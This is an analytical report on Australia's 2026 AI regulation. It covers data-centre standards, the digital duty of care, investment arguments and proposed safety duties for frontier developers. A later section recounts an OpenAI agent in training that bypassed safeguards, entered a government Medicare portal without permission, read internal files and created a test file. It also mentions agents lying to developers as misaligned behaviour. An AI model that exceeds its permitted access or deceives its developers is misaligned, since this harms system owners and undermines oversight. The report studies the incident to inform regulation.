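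SBS News put Husic's phrase "doomed to failure" in a headline about the whole AI plan, which made his remark look broader than it was. His reasoning does not apply to the data centre duties, since a legal obligation to pay for new power supply is not self-regulation. It applies much better to everything the plan left out. A lender that spends money testing its software for bias while its competitors don't is in the position Husic described.

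Husic wanted an AI Act whose aims included minimising harm to children, protecting physical and mental wellbeing, and preserving civil liberties (ABC News, 2026). Ayres replied that existing laws gave enough protection when properly enforced, and that he was "yet to be persuaded" that an Act written in 2026 would be adequate.

Matulionyte reported that in July leading economists and AI researchers publicly urged governments and technology companies around the world to prepare for AI to reshape the economy faster, and on a bigger scale, than the Industrial Revolution did. This is weaker support for the critics because the group was not commenting on the Standards. Its warning is still relevant to the Standards' scope, because the July plan contained no duty that dealt with job losses.

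### A refused loan under existing law

Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's application for a home loan because her earnings stopped for two years while she cared for a child. She may have a claim under the Sex Discrimination Act 1984, which covers loans and prohibits criteria that look neutral but disadvantage women, unless the bank can show that they are reasonable. But she first has to suspect the software and then show how it affects women in general, and the bank has the data she would need to do that.

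If the software had marked her down for her postcode, the law would help her less. Living in a poor suburb is not a protected characteristic, although she could try to argue that the postcode stood in for race. Responsible-lending law stops banks from making unsuitable loans but does not entitle anyone to a suitable one. Under privacy law she can see and correct her credit report. From 10 December 2026, organisations must also describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decision they leave to computer programs. She could then learn that the bank uses such a program, but not why it refused her.

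Ayres's answer is better enforcement, which would help with the gap in her earnings but do little about the postcode, because there may be no rule to enforce. If a home loan counted as high-risk, the 2024 guardrails would probably have covered both. The bank would have had to test the software, tell her that AI was involved and let her challenge the result.

Lending is one of the better-supervised uses of AI. Banks need a credit licence that obliges them to lend "efficiently, honestly and fairly", so the corporate regulator, ASIC, could examine their lending software before anyone complained. Employers need no licence to hire people, and no comparable regulator supervises the programs they use to rank applicants.

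### The five priorities of 20 July

The government gave a fuller answer five days after the speech, when six ministers issued its *AI Consumer safety priorities* (on 20 July, according to the law firm Gadens). None of the five priorities depends on the Standards. In effect, the ministers were saying that a narrow AI law is acceptable because other laws and policies will cover the rest.

They used different verbs for the five commitments, promising to legislate only on the digital duty of care. The other four could end without any change in the law. Fraser's main objection was that most of the priorities were old policies that the government had neglected for months or years.

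| Priority | Lead minister | Commitment in July 2026 | Earlier history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Communications minister | Legislate | Government promised it in late 2024 |
| Privacy | Attorney-General | Consult on a second round of reform | Attorney-General promised the consultation in 2024 |
| Safety at work | Employment minister | Pursue it through a forum of government, employers and unions | Forum had already agreed on it as one of five priorities |
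| Consumer law | Assistant minister for competition | Examine options | Treasury found the law basically fit for AI in October 2025 |
| Automated decisions by federal agencies | Attorney-General | Develop a framework | Robodebt royal commission recommended reform in July 2023 |

An old policy isn't necessarily a bad one, and the government passed the duty of care within about four months. It is less clear how far the other four had progressed by December 2026.

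The consumer-law priority covers two new practices. Gadens defines "surveillance pricing" as using AI and personal data to charge each customer based on what the seller infers they are willing to pay. In "agentic commerce", an AI agent makes purchases for a consumer with little supervision. Fraser found it hard to see why consumer risks had become a priority so soon after Treasury had been broadly satisfied with the law. The ministers didn't explain the change. One possible reason is that Treasury had looked at AI products, whereas surveillance pricing can affect people who never chose to use AI.

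On workplace issues, the forum can discuss problems and make recommendations, but the ministers did not promise that any rules would follow. Fan Yang of the University of Melbourne told the Science Media Centre that the gig economy had already brought longer hours, insecure work and management by algorithm. She said Australia had been slow to regulate it and was again not acting before harm occurred.

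The framework for federal agencies comes closest to addressing the Lowy commentator's concern about government decisions. Robodebt showed why it is needed. Under that scheme, the federal government averaged people's annual income across fortnights and used the results to demand welfare repayments that many of them did not owe. The scheme used simple arithmetic, so a rule that covered only AI would have missed it. The ministers promised a framework for automated decisions in general, which suits this problem better. But it would not cover state agencies, which do most of Australia's policing.

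Fraser also asked who would coordinate the five pieces. The July release names a minister for each but gives the Office of AI no role. Fraser thought the AI Safety Institute's four-year budget was too small for the range of work the government expected. He wanted the Institute to have more money, greater independence and stronger powers to hold AI companies to account. The government had also scrapped an expert AI advisory body in February 2026, after spending 15 months and $200,000 on convening it.

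### The digital duty of care

Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026 on 25 November. The government had published a draft on 8 September in *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) and taken comments for two weeks. The lower house passed the bill in October with 23 amendments, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). The Coalition then opposed it, so Communications Minister Anika Wells secured the Greens' votes in the Senate by accepting larger fines and a right for Australians to sue.

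The law requires online services to look for foreseeable risks and reduce them before they cause harm. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that platforms must assess their risks in writing every year and give under-18s extra protection from pornography and from material about suicide and eating disorders. Social media companies must let users switch off algorithmic feeds. The duty replaces existing industry codes and excludes low-risk services such as, in Wells's example, a café's website.

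The Digital Duty of Care legislation covers AI companies. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists chatbot providers alongside social media, gaming and app companies. The independent MP Kate Chaney also secured an amendment on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them instead of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that services must protect children from such behaviour, but that children may still use chatbots.

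A company that breaches the duty faces a fine of A$109 million or up to 5% of its global revenue. The right to sue fills a gap in the government's original design. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said the earlier version aimed to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated way to seek compensation afterwards (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*).

The main duty takes effect in a year. By 4 December, the eSafety Commissioner could already issue removal and blocking notices against apps and websites used mainly to make fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

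In July, Fraser had called the duty of care a "possible bright spot" because it could be general and flexible enough to cover many harms from AI. The law that Parliament passed is narrower. It deals with seriously harmful material and conduct online. Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care*, a law firm's note on the September draft, gives child exploitation and pro-terror material as examples. The law suits cases such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. It would probably not help the woman whose bank refused her a loan, because a credit decision is not harmful material. Wells's law was not written for the bank's software, although her own principle, "If you build it, you should be responsible for its risks", would cover it.

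Even this law was criticised as too vague. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the opposition's communications spokeswoman, Sarah Henderson, said it relied on "undefined concepts of harm". US officials also called its requirements vague and said that the law threatened free speech and American companies' business models. A duty of care for every use of AI would be much easier to criticise as vague, which is a reason to prefer specific duties for uses such as lending and hiring, but not a reason to have no duties at all.

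### What the November safety duties answered

In November, Albanese added six safety duties for frontier AI developers to the Standards and proposed a regulator that could penalise those developers. This partly meets Johnson's call for enforceable requirements. It also partly answers two July complaints that Rintoul reported, the Greens' call for a regulator with statutory powers and the opposition's question about whether the law would cover AI or only data centres. The law would now cover both, if Parliament passes it. Independent checks of frontier models could also detect the danger Walker-Munro raised, if they test whether the models help with biological weapons.

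The November duties do not resolve the complaint about everyday uses of AI, because they fall on the companies that develop the most capable models. A bank can refuse loans using a small scoring program that no frontier company helped build. Even if the bank builds its software on a frontier model, checking that model for dangerous capabilities would not show whether the lending criteria are fair. The same is true of an employer or a welfare agency. For all three, the rules in December 2026 were still general law and voluntary guidance, plus whatever might come of the four July priorities that the government had not promised to legislate.

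## The case that binding rules will cost investment

Business groups feared that the duties Albanese had announced would raise costs, slow approvals and send data centres to other countries. The Productivity Commission had already argued that a government shouldn't write laws for AI until it knows what its existing laws fail to cover. Most of these critics accepted the idea of national rules, and some asked for them.

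### Checking existing law first

The Productivity Commission made its case before the Standards existed. In its interim report of August 2025, it recommended pausing all work on the mandatory guardrails, as the law firm Allens told clients in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). In the release for that report, titled *Harnessing data and digital technology*, Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI "could see Australia fall behind the curve". The Commission published its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), eight days after the National AI Plan and welcomed the plan's reliance on existing law.

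The commissioners wanted each agency to work through a fixed order of questions, which they called a gap analysis. The agency first asks how people use AI in its field, and whether that use raises the risk of serious harm compared with not using AI. It then checks whether existing law covers the extra risk, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement. If it doesn't, the government amends that law or writes a technology-neutral one. The government writes a law specific to AI only for uses where neither of these would work. The commissioners' model was a review by the medicines and medical devices regulator, which found its law largely suited to AI but listed definitions and responsibilities that needed more work.

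The Commission did not rule out technology-specific law. It gave the example of cars, which must meet Australian design rules before they can be imported because the government judged that general law would not deal with design defects well enough. But it thought such laws often leave a loophole for anyone who causes the same harm by other means, and often discourage people from using the new technology even where it is no more dangerous than the old.

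It had three objections to the mandatory guardrails:

- The proposal ignored what existing law, or a new technology-neutral law, could do about high-risk uses.
- It treated powerful general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, which could capture everyday tools such as ChatGPT and Claude.
- It regulated processes, such as testing and risk management, which do not directly prevent harm and which some industries already have to follow.

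The first objection is the most persuasive, because officials had proposed the guardrails before most of the reviews were finished. The Human Technology Institute suggested conducting the reviews and developing the guardrails at the same time. The Commission replied that the government would then have designed the guardrails without the reviews' results. That is true, but the Commission set no deadline for the reviews beyond "as soon as possible", and many participants in its inquiry worried about the harm that could occur in the meantime.

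The third objection is weaker where harm is hard to see, as with the refused home loan. In such cases, a rule about process, such as a duty to test the software, makes a rule about outcomes enforceable.

The July power duties would have difficulty passing the Commission's test. The Commission noted that environmental pressure from high energy demand is not unique to AI. A technology-neutral law would therefore make any very large new electricity user, including a smelter, pay for new supply. The November duties for frontier developers would pass the test more easily, since existing law puts few obligations on companies that train models.

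### What the $116 billion estimate measures

The Commission's best-known estimate is that AI could add $116 billion to the Australian economy over the next decade. This figure does not measure how much of that gain a given law would cost.

The Commission began with studies of AI's effect on multifactor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Their predictions ranged from a 0.5% to a 13% gain over ten years. After examining the studies' assumptions, the Commission judged that a gain above 2.3% was likely. It calculated that this would raise labour productivity by about 4.3%, and applied that increase to current population, employment and working hours. It called the result a "back of the envelope estimate". The same calculation gives $26 billion if it uses the lowest productivity gain in the studies.

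Australia's GDP was about $2.7 trillion in 2023–24, and 4.3% of that is roughly $116 billion. The figure therefore looks like the increase in annual output at the end of the decade rather than a ten-year total.

To estimate the cost of regulation, the Commission would have needed to compare adoption with and without a particular law. It didn't do this for the guardrails, and it could not have done it for the Standards. Given the $116 billion figure, a law that seriously slowed adoption would be expensive. But rules for large data centres might not slow adoption, since Australian businesses can often use models that run overseas.

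### Compliance cost and delay

The best measured evidence on compliance costs comes from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. The Commission cited a 2018 survey in which firms with at least 5,000 employees reported spending more than US$3 million on average to prepare for it. Costs were higher for smaller firms relative to their size. Other studies comparing Europe with the United States found that European firms cut data storage by 26% and that investment in technology ventures fell by 24%. Another found that the number of apps entering the market halved.

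The Commission acknowledged that most of this evidence is short-term, so the effects may have faded as firms adapted. But it also noted that comparing the two regions understates the law's effect, because many American firms had to follow the European law too.

These costs are serious, but they are more relevant to a broad AI Act than to the July plan. The European law applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including small shops with mailing lists. The July duties would fall on the owners of large data centres, who already employ planners, lawyers and energy specialists. Their main expense would be new power supply. Neither the Business Council of Australia nor the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry estimated that expense in their July statements, which would have been difficult before the government had said how much supply it would require.

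Firms can also delay investing because they expect a law, whatever it ends up containing. The Australian Information Industry Association told the Commission that unfinished legislation had created a "wait-and-see" effect on investment. The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know whether the guardrails were still coming, and when. The health company Montu said unclear rules made it hesitant, but that having no clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

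These claims come from companies with a stake in the outcome, and they don't measure how much investment anyone delayed. The government could also have solved the problem they describe by either passing the guardrails or dropping them. In *AIIA Welcomes Australian Governments Proposed AI Mandatory Guardrails and Voluntary Standard* (2024), the Association urged the government to adopt the guardrails before the next election. By 2025 it preferred existing law, with any new rules confined to high-risk uses.

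### Projects that could go elsewhere

In *The AI opportunity Australia needs to take* (2026), published two days after Albanese's speech, Bran Black called AI "fundamentally an investment race" and warned that Australia could lose out to Asia, India, Canada and the United States. Black, chief executive of the Business Council, which represents large companies, supported "the concept of Australian standards" but said much would depend on the detail. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *AI opportunity significant, but detail will be critical* (2026) similarly warns that heavy regulation would deter investors.

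The argument is most convincing for data centres that train models, the kind the Office of AI is particularly trying to attract. A company can train a model in one country and sell it everywhere, so it can choose the site with the cheapest power and the easiest rules. A centre that stores records for Australian banks or hospitals has better reasons to be in Australia.

Black's evidence was "the consistent feedback" he hears in Australia and overseas. He did not name a project or compare the costs of building in different countries. Charlton's account of blocked projects in the United States shows that developers face obstacles elsewhere too. The Commission found that jurisdictions with 49% of the OECD's combined GDP had passed no AI-specific law by December 2025. But that figure covers laws on the development and use of AI, so it doesn't show where a developer can get a grid connection without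 paying for new power generation.

The Coalition complained more about confusion and unions. In November 2025 its industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, accused the government of "dithering" and "mixed messages", and called for "serious, coordinated national leadership", Information Age reported. He also warned that AI must not become a "trojan horse" for unions seeking more workplace influence. Black likewise wanted workplace settings that "deliver balance, not union demands". The July plan imposed no workplace duties, so the concern about unions was about what the government might do next.

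American trade pressure is another risk. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American technology companies. Losing access to American chips would hurt data centre developers far more than a water rule. The US criticism in November 2026, however, targeted the digital duty of care, which is separate from the Standards. The power and water duties would be hard to call discriminatory, because they would apply to an Australian operator as well as to Microsoft. The copyright and frontier safety rules are more open to that complaint, because American companies build many of the models they would affect.

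### One national rule or one more

The Prime Minister's department answered the investment argument in its September consultation paper, *Getting it right* (PM&C 2026), by expanding on Albanese's promise of faster approvals. The department accepted that Australia "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment", and argued that consistent standards would give industry more certainty and complement state approvals without duplicating them.

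Much of industry agrees that the rules should be nationally consistent. The Queenslander's *Don’t scare off data centre investment* (2026) reports that the Business Council told the consultation that investment would increasingly go elsewhere "without a clear and nationally consistent regulatory environment". After National Cabinet backed mandatory standards in August, the Green Building Council of Australia praised them in *GBCA welcomes commitment to national standards for sustainable data centres* (2026) as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

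The Business Council made its support conditional on states and councils continuing to assess projects through their existing planning systems, with a "single front door" to coordinate them and no separate federal process. The federal government could meet this condition by writing the standard and leaving the states to check compliance as part of the applications they already handle. If it set up its own assessment, developers would face the extra delay that the Business Council fears.

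The states are still making their own rules. In September, Victoria published *The Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan* (2026), which sets state requirements on location, energy, water and jobs, the main subjects of the national standards. The Victorian minister, Anthony Carbines, said the state had supported the national approach and that investors "require clarity and predictability". Queensland and the Northern Territory had claimed a victory over Albanese's renewable energy plan, according to Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026). A developer could have to meet a national minimum and different, stricter rules in several states.

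The government's record also weakens its promise of certainty. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry noted that the government had already taken "multiple approaches to AI" and hoped it wouldn't change its approach again. Four months later Albanese added the safety duties for frontier developers. The Senate could change the bill further, as it did with the digital duty of care. The Queenslander reports that independent senator David Pocock wants a 5% levy on data centres, which the Parliamentary Budget Office estimated would raise $500 million by 2030. Investors therefore can't assume they will face no costs beyond those of the July duties.

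### Investment since July

Three Australian data centre companies changed their plans in October 2026. Ganglani (2026), in *Community opposition just cost Australia's NextDC 42% of its market value*, describes all three:

| Company | What it did | Reported reason or setting |
|---|---|---|
| NextDC | Cut its revenue forecast by A$140 million and capital spending by A$750 million; put new projects and land purchases on hold | Community opposition and delays to grid works |
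| Firmus | Cancelled its share market float and turned to private funding | Investors' doubts about its debt and lack of a building record |
| AirTrunk | Postponed the listing of a property trust in Singapore | A sell-off of AI stocks |

Ganglani does not list the Standards among the reasons. Firmus and AirTrunk changed how they would raise money, which is different from withdrawing a project. Data centre and AI infrastructure companies in the United States and South Korea also lost value that month, so Australian policy can't explain the whole fall.

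NextDC is the clearest case of halted construction, but it supports the government's argument about social licence more than it supports the business lobby. The network company Jemena had suspended work on a bigger power supply for NextDC's M3 site in Melbourne, citing local opposition and the lack of council consent, and did not expect to restart before February 2027. NextDC's shares fell by almost 42% in a day. In the same week, The Queenslander reported that the Business Council had said developers "already engage communities" early enough to inform planning. NextDC evidently concluded that it had not done so, because it said in November that it would avoid sites near homes and consult neighbours earlier, according to EconoTimes' *NEXTDC Shifts Data-Center Plans After Melbourne Community Backlash* (2026).

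The Standards might not have saved the project. The dispute was over a network company's power works, and requiring the data centre's owner to consult would not by itself have secured the council's consent. A national rule could help future projects by steering them away from housing before anyone buys the land.

None of this disproves the warning about lost investment. The duties were not yet law, and the government still had to settle most of the numbers that would determine their cost. A company that chose another country would not need to announce it, and one negotiating with the Office of AI would have a reason not to blame the Standards in public.

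## Safety duties for frontier AI developers

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was still developing got into an Australian government website without permission. No Australian business was using the agent, so a law that regulated only the users of AI would not have applied. The 2024 paper on mandatory guardrails had identified this gap. On 10 November 2026, Albanese proposed to close part of it. He said the bill planned for early 2027 would include six duties for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and a regulator to enforce them.

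### The Medicare portal breach

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare and welfare payments, runs it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

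The non-public data was mostly about the website itself. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. Albanese said in November that there was a "clear indication" the agent had obtained no personal details, and called the incident "minor" in privacy terms. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), published on a website that tracks AI incidents, takes those remarks from the Guardian. The Guardian also reported that the agent had accessed three other systems in June.

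The delay in telling anyone was longer than the size of the incident would suggest:

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, once staff had read its email, Services Australia |
| 19 to 23 September | 4 days | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials as well |

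OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the company may have known slightly earlier. At 2.42am on 10 September, it emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about a day and a half later in a daily sweep, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Officials then worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

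Albanese told the public about the breach on 23 September in New York. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response, and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. The breach involved an internal model without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Albanese told reporters that the company had been constructive since the breach became public, but in November he and three other ministers called the disclosure "inadequate".

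OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologise to the Joint Select Committee running Parliament's inquiry into AI. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, reports that Kwon told the hearing on 6 October about new measures to prevent a repeat of the breaches. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. On 12 October, four weeks before the government announced the six duties, the committee gave advice in a letter instead of waiting for its final report.

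### The rapid review

The government published the terms of reference for a "rapid review" on 24 September, the day after Albanese's disclosure. His own department led it, working with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the electronic intelligence and cyber security agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The Office of AI took part too. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked for recommendations on five subjects:

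- when and how people should report AI-driven cyber incidents
- which federal bodies should handle them, and how those bodies should share information
- what AI companies should have to tell the government
- whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement deter such incidents
- how to strengthen the government's own systems

The government released 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but it did not release the review's findings. Outsiders therefore can't check the recommendations against the findings, which matters because the officials were partly examining themselves. Services Australia ran the website and the inbox, and the review also covered the nine days it took for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office.

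Accepting Recommendation 3 commits the government only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, which means an AI system acting against its developer's intentions. *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Albanese went further than the review by promising legislation on the same day.

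In Recommendation 4, the officials suggested protecting developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses. OpenAI found the June incident by going back through old training runs. A reporting duty could further discourage such searches, because a company has a reason not to look if every discovery can lead to a fine. The suggested protection is modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber attack, so that the company can ask for help without supplying evidence against itself.

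### What the six duties would require

Ministers have not said which models count as frontier AI. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, and Australia could choose a similar threshold. It could instead define the models by their capabilities, which are closer to the actual concern but harder to establish before testing. Either definition has to include unreleased models, because a law limited to products on sale in Australia would not have covered the agent that prompted it.

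The wording of the duties is also provisional. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six standards that companies "would be subject to", while the Guardian reported that the government would "consider" six obligations.

Developers would have to maintain **security controls** at every stage of development and deployment. The term could mean protecting a model from outsiders, such as thieves trying to copy it, or preventing the model from harming outsiders, for instance by limiting which websites an agent can reach during training and monitoring what it does on them. The first meaning is more usual in computer security, but only the second is relevant to the June breach. The bill will need to specify whether it covers both.

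**Risk management.** A developer would have to identify and manage the serious risks of its models. Nobody has defined "serious", and a break-in that exposed no personal details might not qualify. The announced duty also leaves open what happens when a company finds a risk it can't reduce. None of the six duties, as announced, would require a developer to stop training a model or keep it off the market.

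**Independent evaluation.** Developers would have to let outsiders assess their models. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called such assessments a crucial part of making AI more secure. The evaluator could be the AI Safety Institute, a foreign government's institute or a private auditor paid by the developer. These would differ a good deal in their independence and in what a developer would let them see. An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished chatbot will learn much less than one who can inspect a model during training and read the records of what it did. The government has not said what would happen if a model did badly.

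**Incident notification** is the duty most closely related to what went wrong in June, and the one ministers have stressed most. Tony Burke, the home affairs and cyber security minister, said that when AI "goes rogue" companies should report it "immediately". The bill's drafters must still settle what a company must report, by when and to whom.

Accounts of the announcement differ on what a company would have to report. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a duty to report hacks, while So describes a duty to report cybersecurity incidents. The review's third recommendation is wider because it covers misaligned behaviour, which need not involve a hack. An agent that lies to its developer during a test is misaligned, but if companies had to report every such case, the regulator would probably receive more reports than it could handle. A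 workable definition of a reportable incident might include every case in which an agent enters a system outside the company without permission, however little it takes, but only more serious cases inside the company.

Ministers have also not said how many hours developers would have to report an incident. Under Australia's critical infrastructure law, operators have 12 hours to report the most serious cyber incidents and 72 hours for others. California's frontier AI law allows 15 days in most cases, but its definition of a critical safety incident largely covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach would probably not have met it. A short deadline could therefore achieve less than a longer one if it applied to a narrower range of incidents.

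**Published frameworks.** Companies would have to maintain and publish a document on how they govern safety and security and manage risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish such documents, so the duty's value depends on whether the law sets minimum contents and penalises companies that depart from their own documents. If the law set penalties but no minimum contents, the safest course for a company would be to promise very little.

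**Response to updated rules.** Developers would have to respond as standards and rules change with the technology. This fits Albanese's wish in July for a law that could adapt, and it may be sensible because a detailed rule could be out of date within a year. But "respond" is vaguer than "comply", and the government hasn't said who would write the updates, how much notice companies would get or whether Parliament could reject a change. As it stands, this is more a description of how the other five duties would change than a separate duty.

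### The regulator and its penalties

On 10 November Albanese announced an intention to create an AI safety regulator, but some reports describe it as if it already existed. White calls it "newly formed", and So writes that the government "has established" it. The regulator can't fine a developer until Parliament passes a law that creates the duties and gives it that power.

The regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute, which tests models but cannot penalise anyone. White reports that together they would provide technical oversight and monitor compliance. The obvious division is for the Institute to test and the regulator to enforce, which would save the government from building two teams of scarce specialists. Developers may currently show the Institute unflattering results because nothing bad will follow. But they will be more guarded if the Institute has to pass results to a body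 that can fine them, so the government will need rules about what the Institute passes on.

Albanese said the regulator could impose "significant" penalties but gave no amount. He also hasn't said whether it would be a new agency or part of an existing one, what its budget would be, or whether it could demand documents and order a company to suspend a model. The power to suspend a model may matter more than the size of the fine, because it could stop an agent that was still misbehaving, while a fine would come long afterwards.

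Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines will work. He told the Guardian that AI companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants their leaders to be criminally liable. His objection is stronger against fixed fines than against fines set as a share of global revenue, such as the digital duty of care's maximum of 5%, because those grow with the company. Even so, a regulator has to be willing to seek such a large fine and able to defend it in court.

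### A possible criminal offence

The eighth recommendation is that the Attorney-General's Department consider changes to the criminal law, in consultation with the federal police, Home Affairs and others. One option is criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the regulatory duties. The other is a new offence for a company that develops a model that causes harm, if it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

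The reason for a new offence is that existing offences depend on a person's state of mind. Under the federal Criminal Code, a person who accesses restricted data commits an offence if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person. OpenAI has said the June access was unintentional, and nothing made public suggests that any employee asked for it. Taylor (2026) also asks, in *Humans or robots?*, who should be legally responsible as AI acts with more autonomy. Burke gave the government's view by adapting the old excuse about guns, saying nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

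Australia already has a model for such an offence. Since September 2024, a company has been criminally liable when its employee or agent bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any director knew about the bribe, but the company has a defence if it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

This approach is harder to apply to AI. Companies have had decades to work out good anti-bribery procedures, but there is much less agreement on the reasonable steps for containing an AI agent in training. A court would need a standard, and the six duties could supply one if the bill makes them specific enough. The recommendation is also broad enough that it might cover harm caused by other people's use of a model. If a criminal downloads a freely available model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, the developer has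 built a model that caused harm. Whether the developer failed to take reasonable steps would depend on whether the law treats releasing the model in that form as unreasonable.

None of this will affect OpenAI's position over the Medicare breach. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that the company would not face criminal penalties for it.

### Would the duties have changed what happened in June?

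A reporter asked Albanese on 10 November whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, and he did not answer directly. The answer depends on definitions the government has not yet written, but the timeline allows a fairly good guess about each stage.

Only the first duty had much chance of preventing the break-in, and only if "security controls" includes containing the model. Even then, requiring controls might not have been enough. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) describes a model that bypassed safeguards during training, which suggests that some controls existed but failed. The law would have needed to require controls that work against a capable agent, tested before the agent could reach the open internet. The risk management duty might have led OpenAI to do that testing if the company had treated intrusion by a model in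 training as a serious risk.

The government would have learned of the incident sooner under a duty to notify, though not as soon as Burke's word "immediately" implies. With a 72-hour limit running from when OpenAI knew, it would have heard by about 15 August, some 26 days earlier than it did. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. To shorten them, the bill would have to make developers monitor their agents during training and review the records promptly. Such a requirement might come under security controls or risk management, but ministers have not specified it. Without it, a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident favours companies that check less.

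The extra 26 days would have been useful. The agent did little damage, but the flaw it found was still there in September, and a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could have found it too. Existing rules on data breaches don't help much in this situation because they generally rely on the organisation that holds the data to report its loss, and Services Australia started investigating only after it read OpenAI's email.

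The government was responsible for the next nine days, and a duty on developers alone would not have fixed them. If the law had named a single recipient with staff on call, the notice would not have gone to an inbox that people checked once a day, but officials would still have needed a rule about whom to tell next. The review covered both subjects.

Independent evaluation would have helped only if the evaluators had tested an internal model before OpenAI gave it that task, and had checked whether a harmless-sounding research job could lead to a break-in. A duty to publish a framework or respond to new rules would probably have changed nothing, because OpenAI already had a published framework and there were no new rules.

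The weakness in the website is a separate problem. CNA reports that on 29 September the government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems. The review may protect Australians from more attacks than the six duties will, because better security also helps against human attackers and agents whose developers ignore Australian law.

### Enforcing the duties against companies abroad

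OpenAI, an American company, responded cooperatively to the November plan. According to So, a spokesperson said it would work with the government on drafting the legislation, and that it was examining the recommendations and continuing its own review of the breach. OpenAI had apologised six weeks earlier, so a less cooperative response would have been awkward. It also has a commercial reason to comply, since it has an office in Sydney and many Australian customers. The regulator could fine a company in that position and expect to collect, though perhaps not quickly. After the eSafety Commissioner fined X, the social media company, A$610,500, X spent almost two years in the Australian courts arguing that it did not have to answer the Commissioner's notice, and lost.

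Duties are much harder to enforce against a developer with no Australian business, even though its agents can reach an Australian website just as easily. In 2021, for example, the privacy regulator ordered Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to stop collecting Australians' images and to delete those it held. In 2024 the regulator gave up pursuing the company, and it was still unclear whether Clearview had obeyed. If Australia adopted South Korea's requirement that large foreign AI providers appoint a local representative, the Australian regulator would have someone to serve with a notice. But that requirement also only works on companies that want to sell in the country.

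Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the duties but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, which meant attracting the computing used to train models. She saw the country's copyright licensing arrangements as the main barrier. Arabia's claim is too strong, because the government has some power over any company that wants Australian customers. It is more persuasive about models in training. An Australian inspector could enter a data centre in Sydney and ask for the records of a training run, but has no right to do so in Texas. Yet hosting some training would not let the regulator inspect the rest, and OpenAI could have run the June agent anywhere.

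Australia needs other governments' help to learn of breaches by developers that its own regulator cannot reach. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to European authorities, but those authorities have no general duty to tell the Australian government. The terms of reference for the rapid review mention Australia's work on common international standards for reporting safety incidents. Australia would hear about these breaches if the countries where companies train frontier models required those companies to notify any government whose systems an agent had entered.

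## Power, water and location rules for large data centres

In July 2026 the government promised to impose duties on large new data centres covering power, water and location. Officials and energy regulators have since proposed how some of these duties would work, while Queensland and the Northern Territory have opposed requiring the new power to be renewable.

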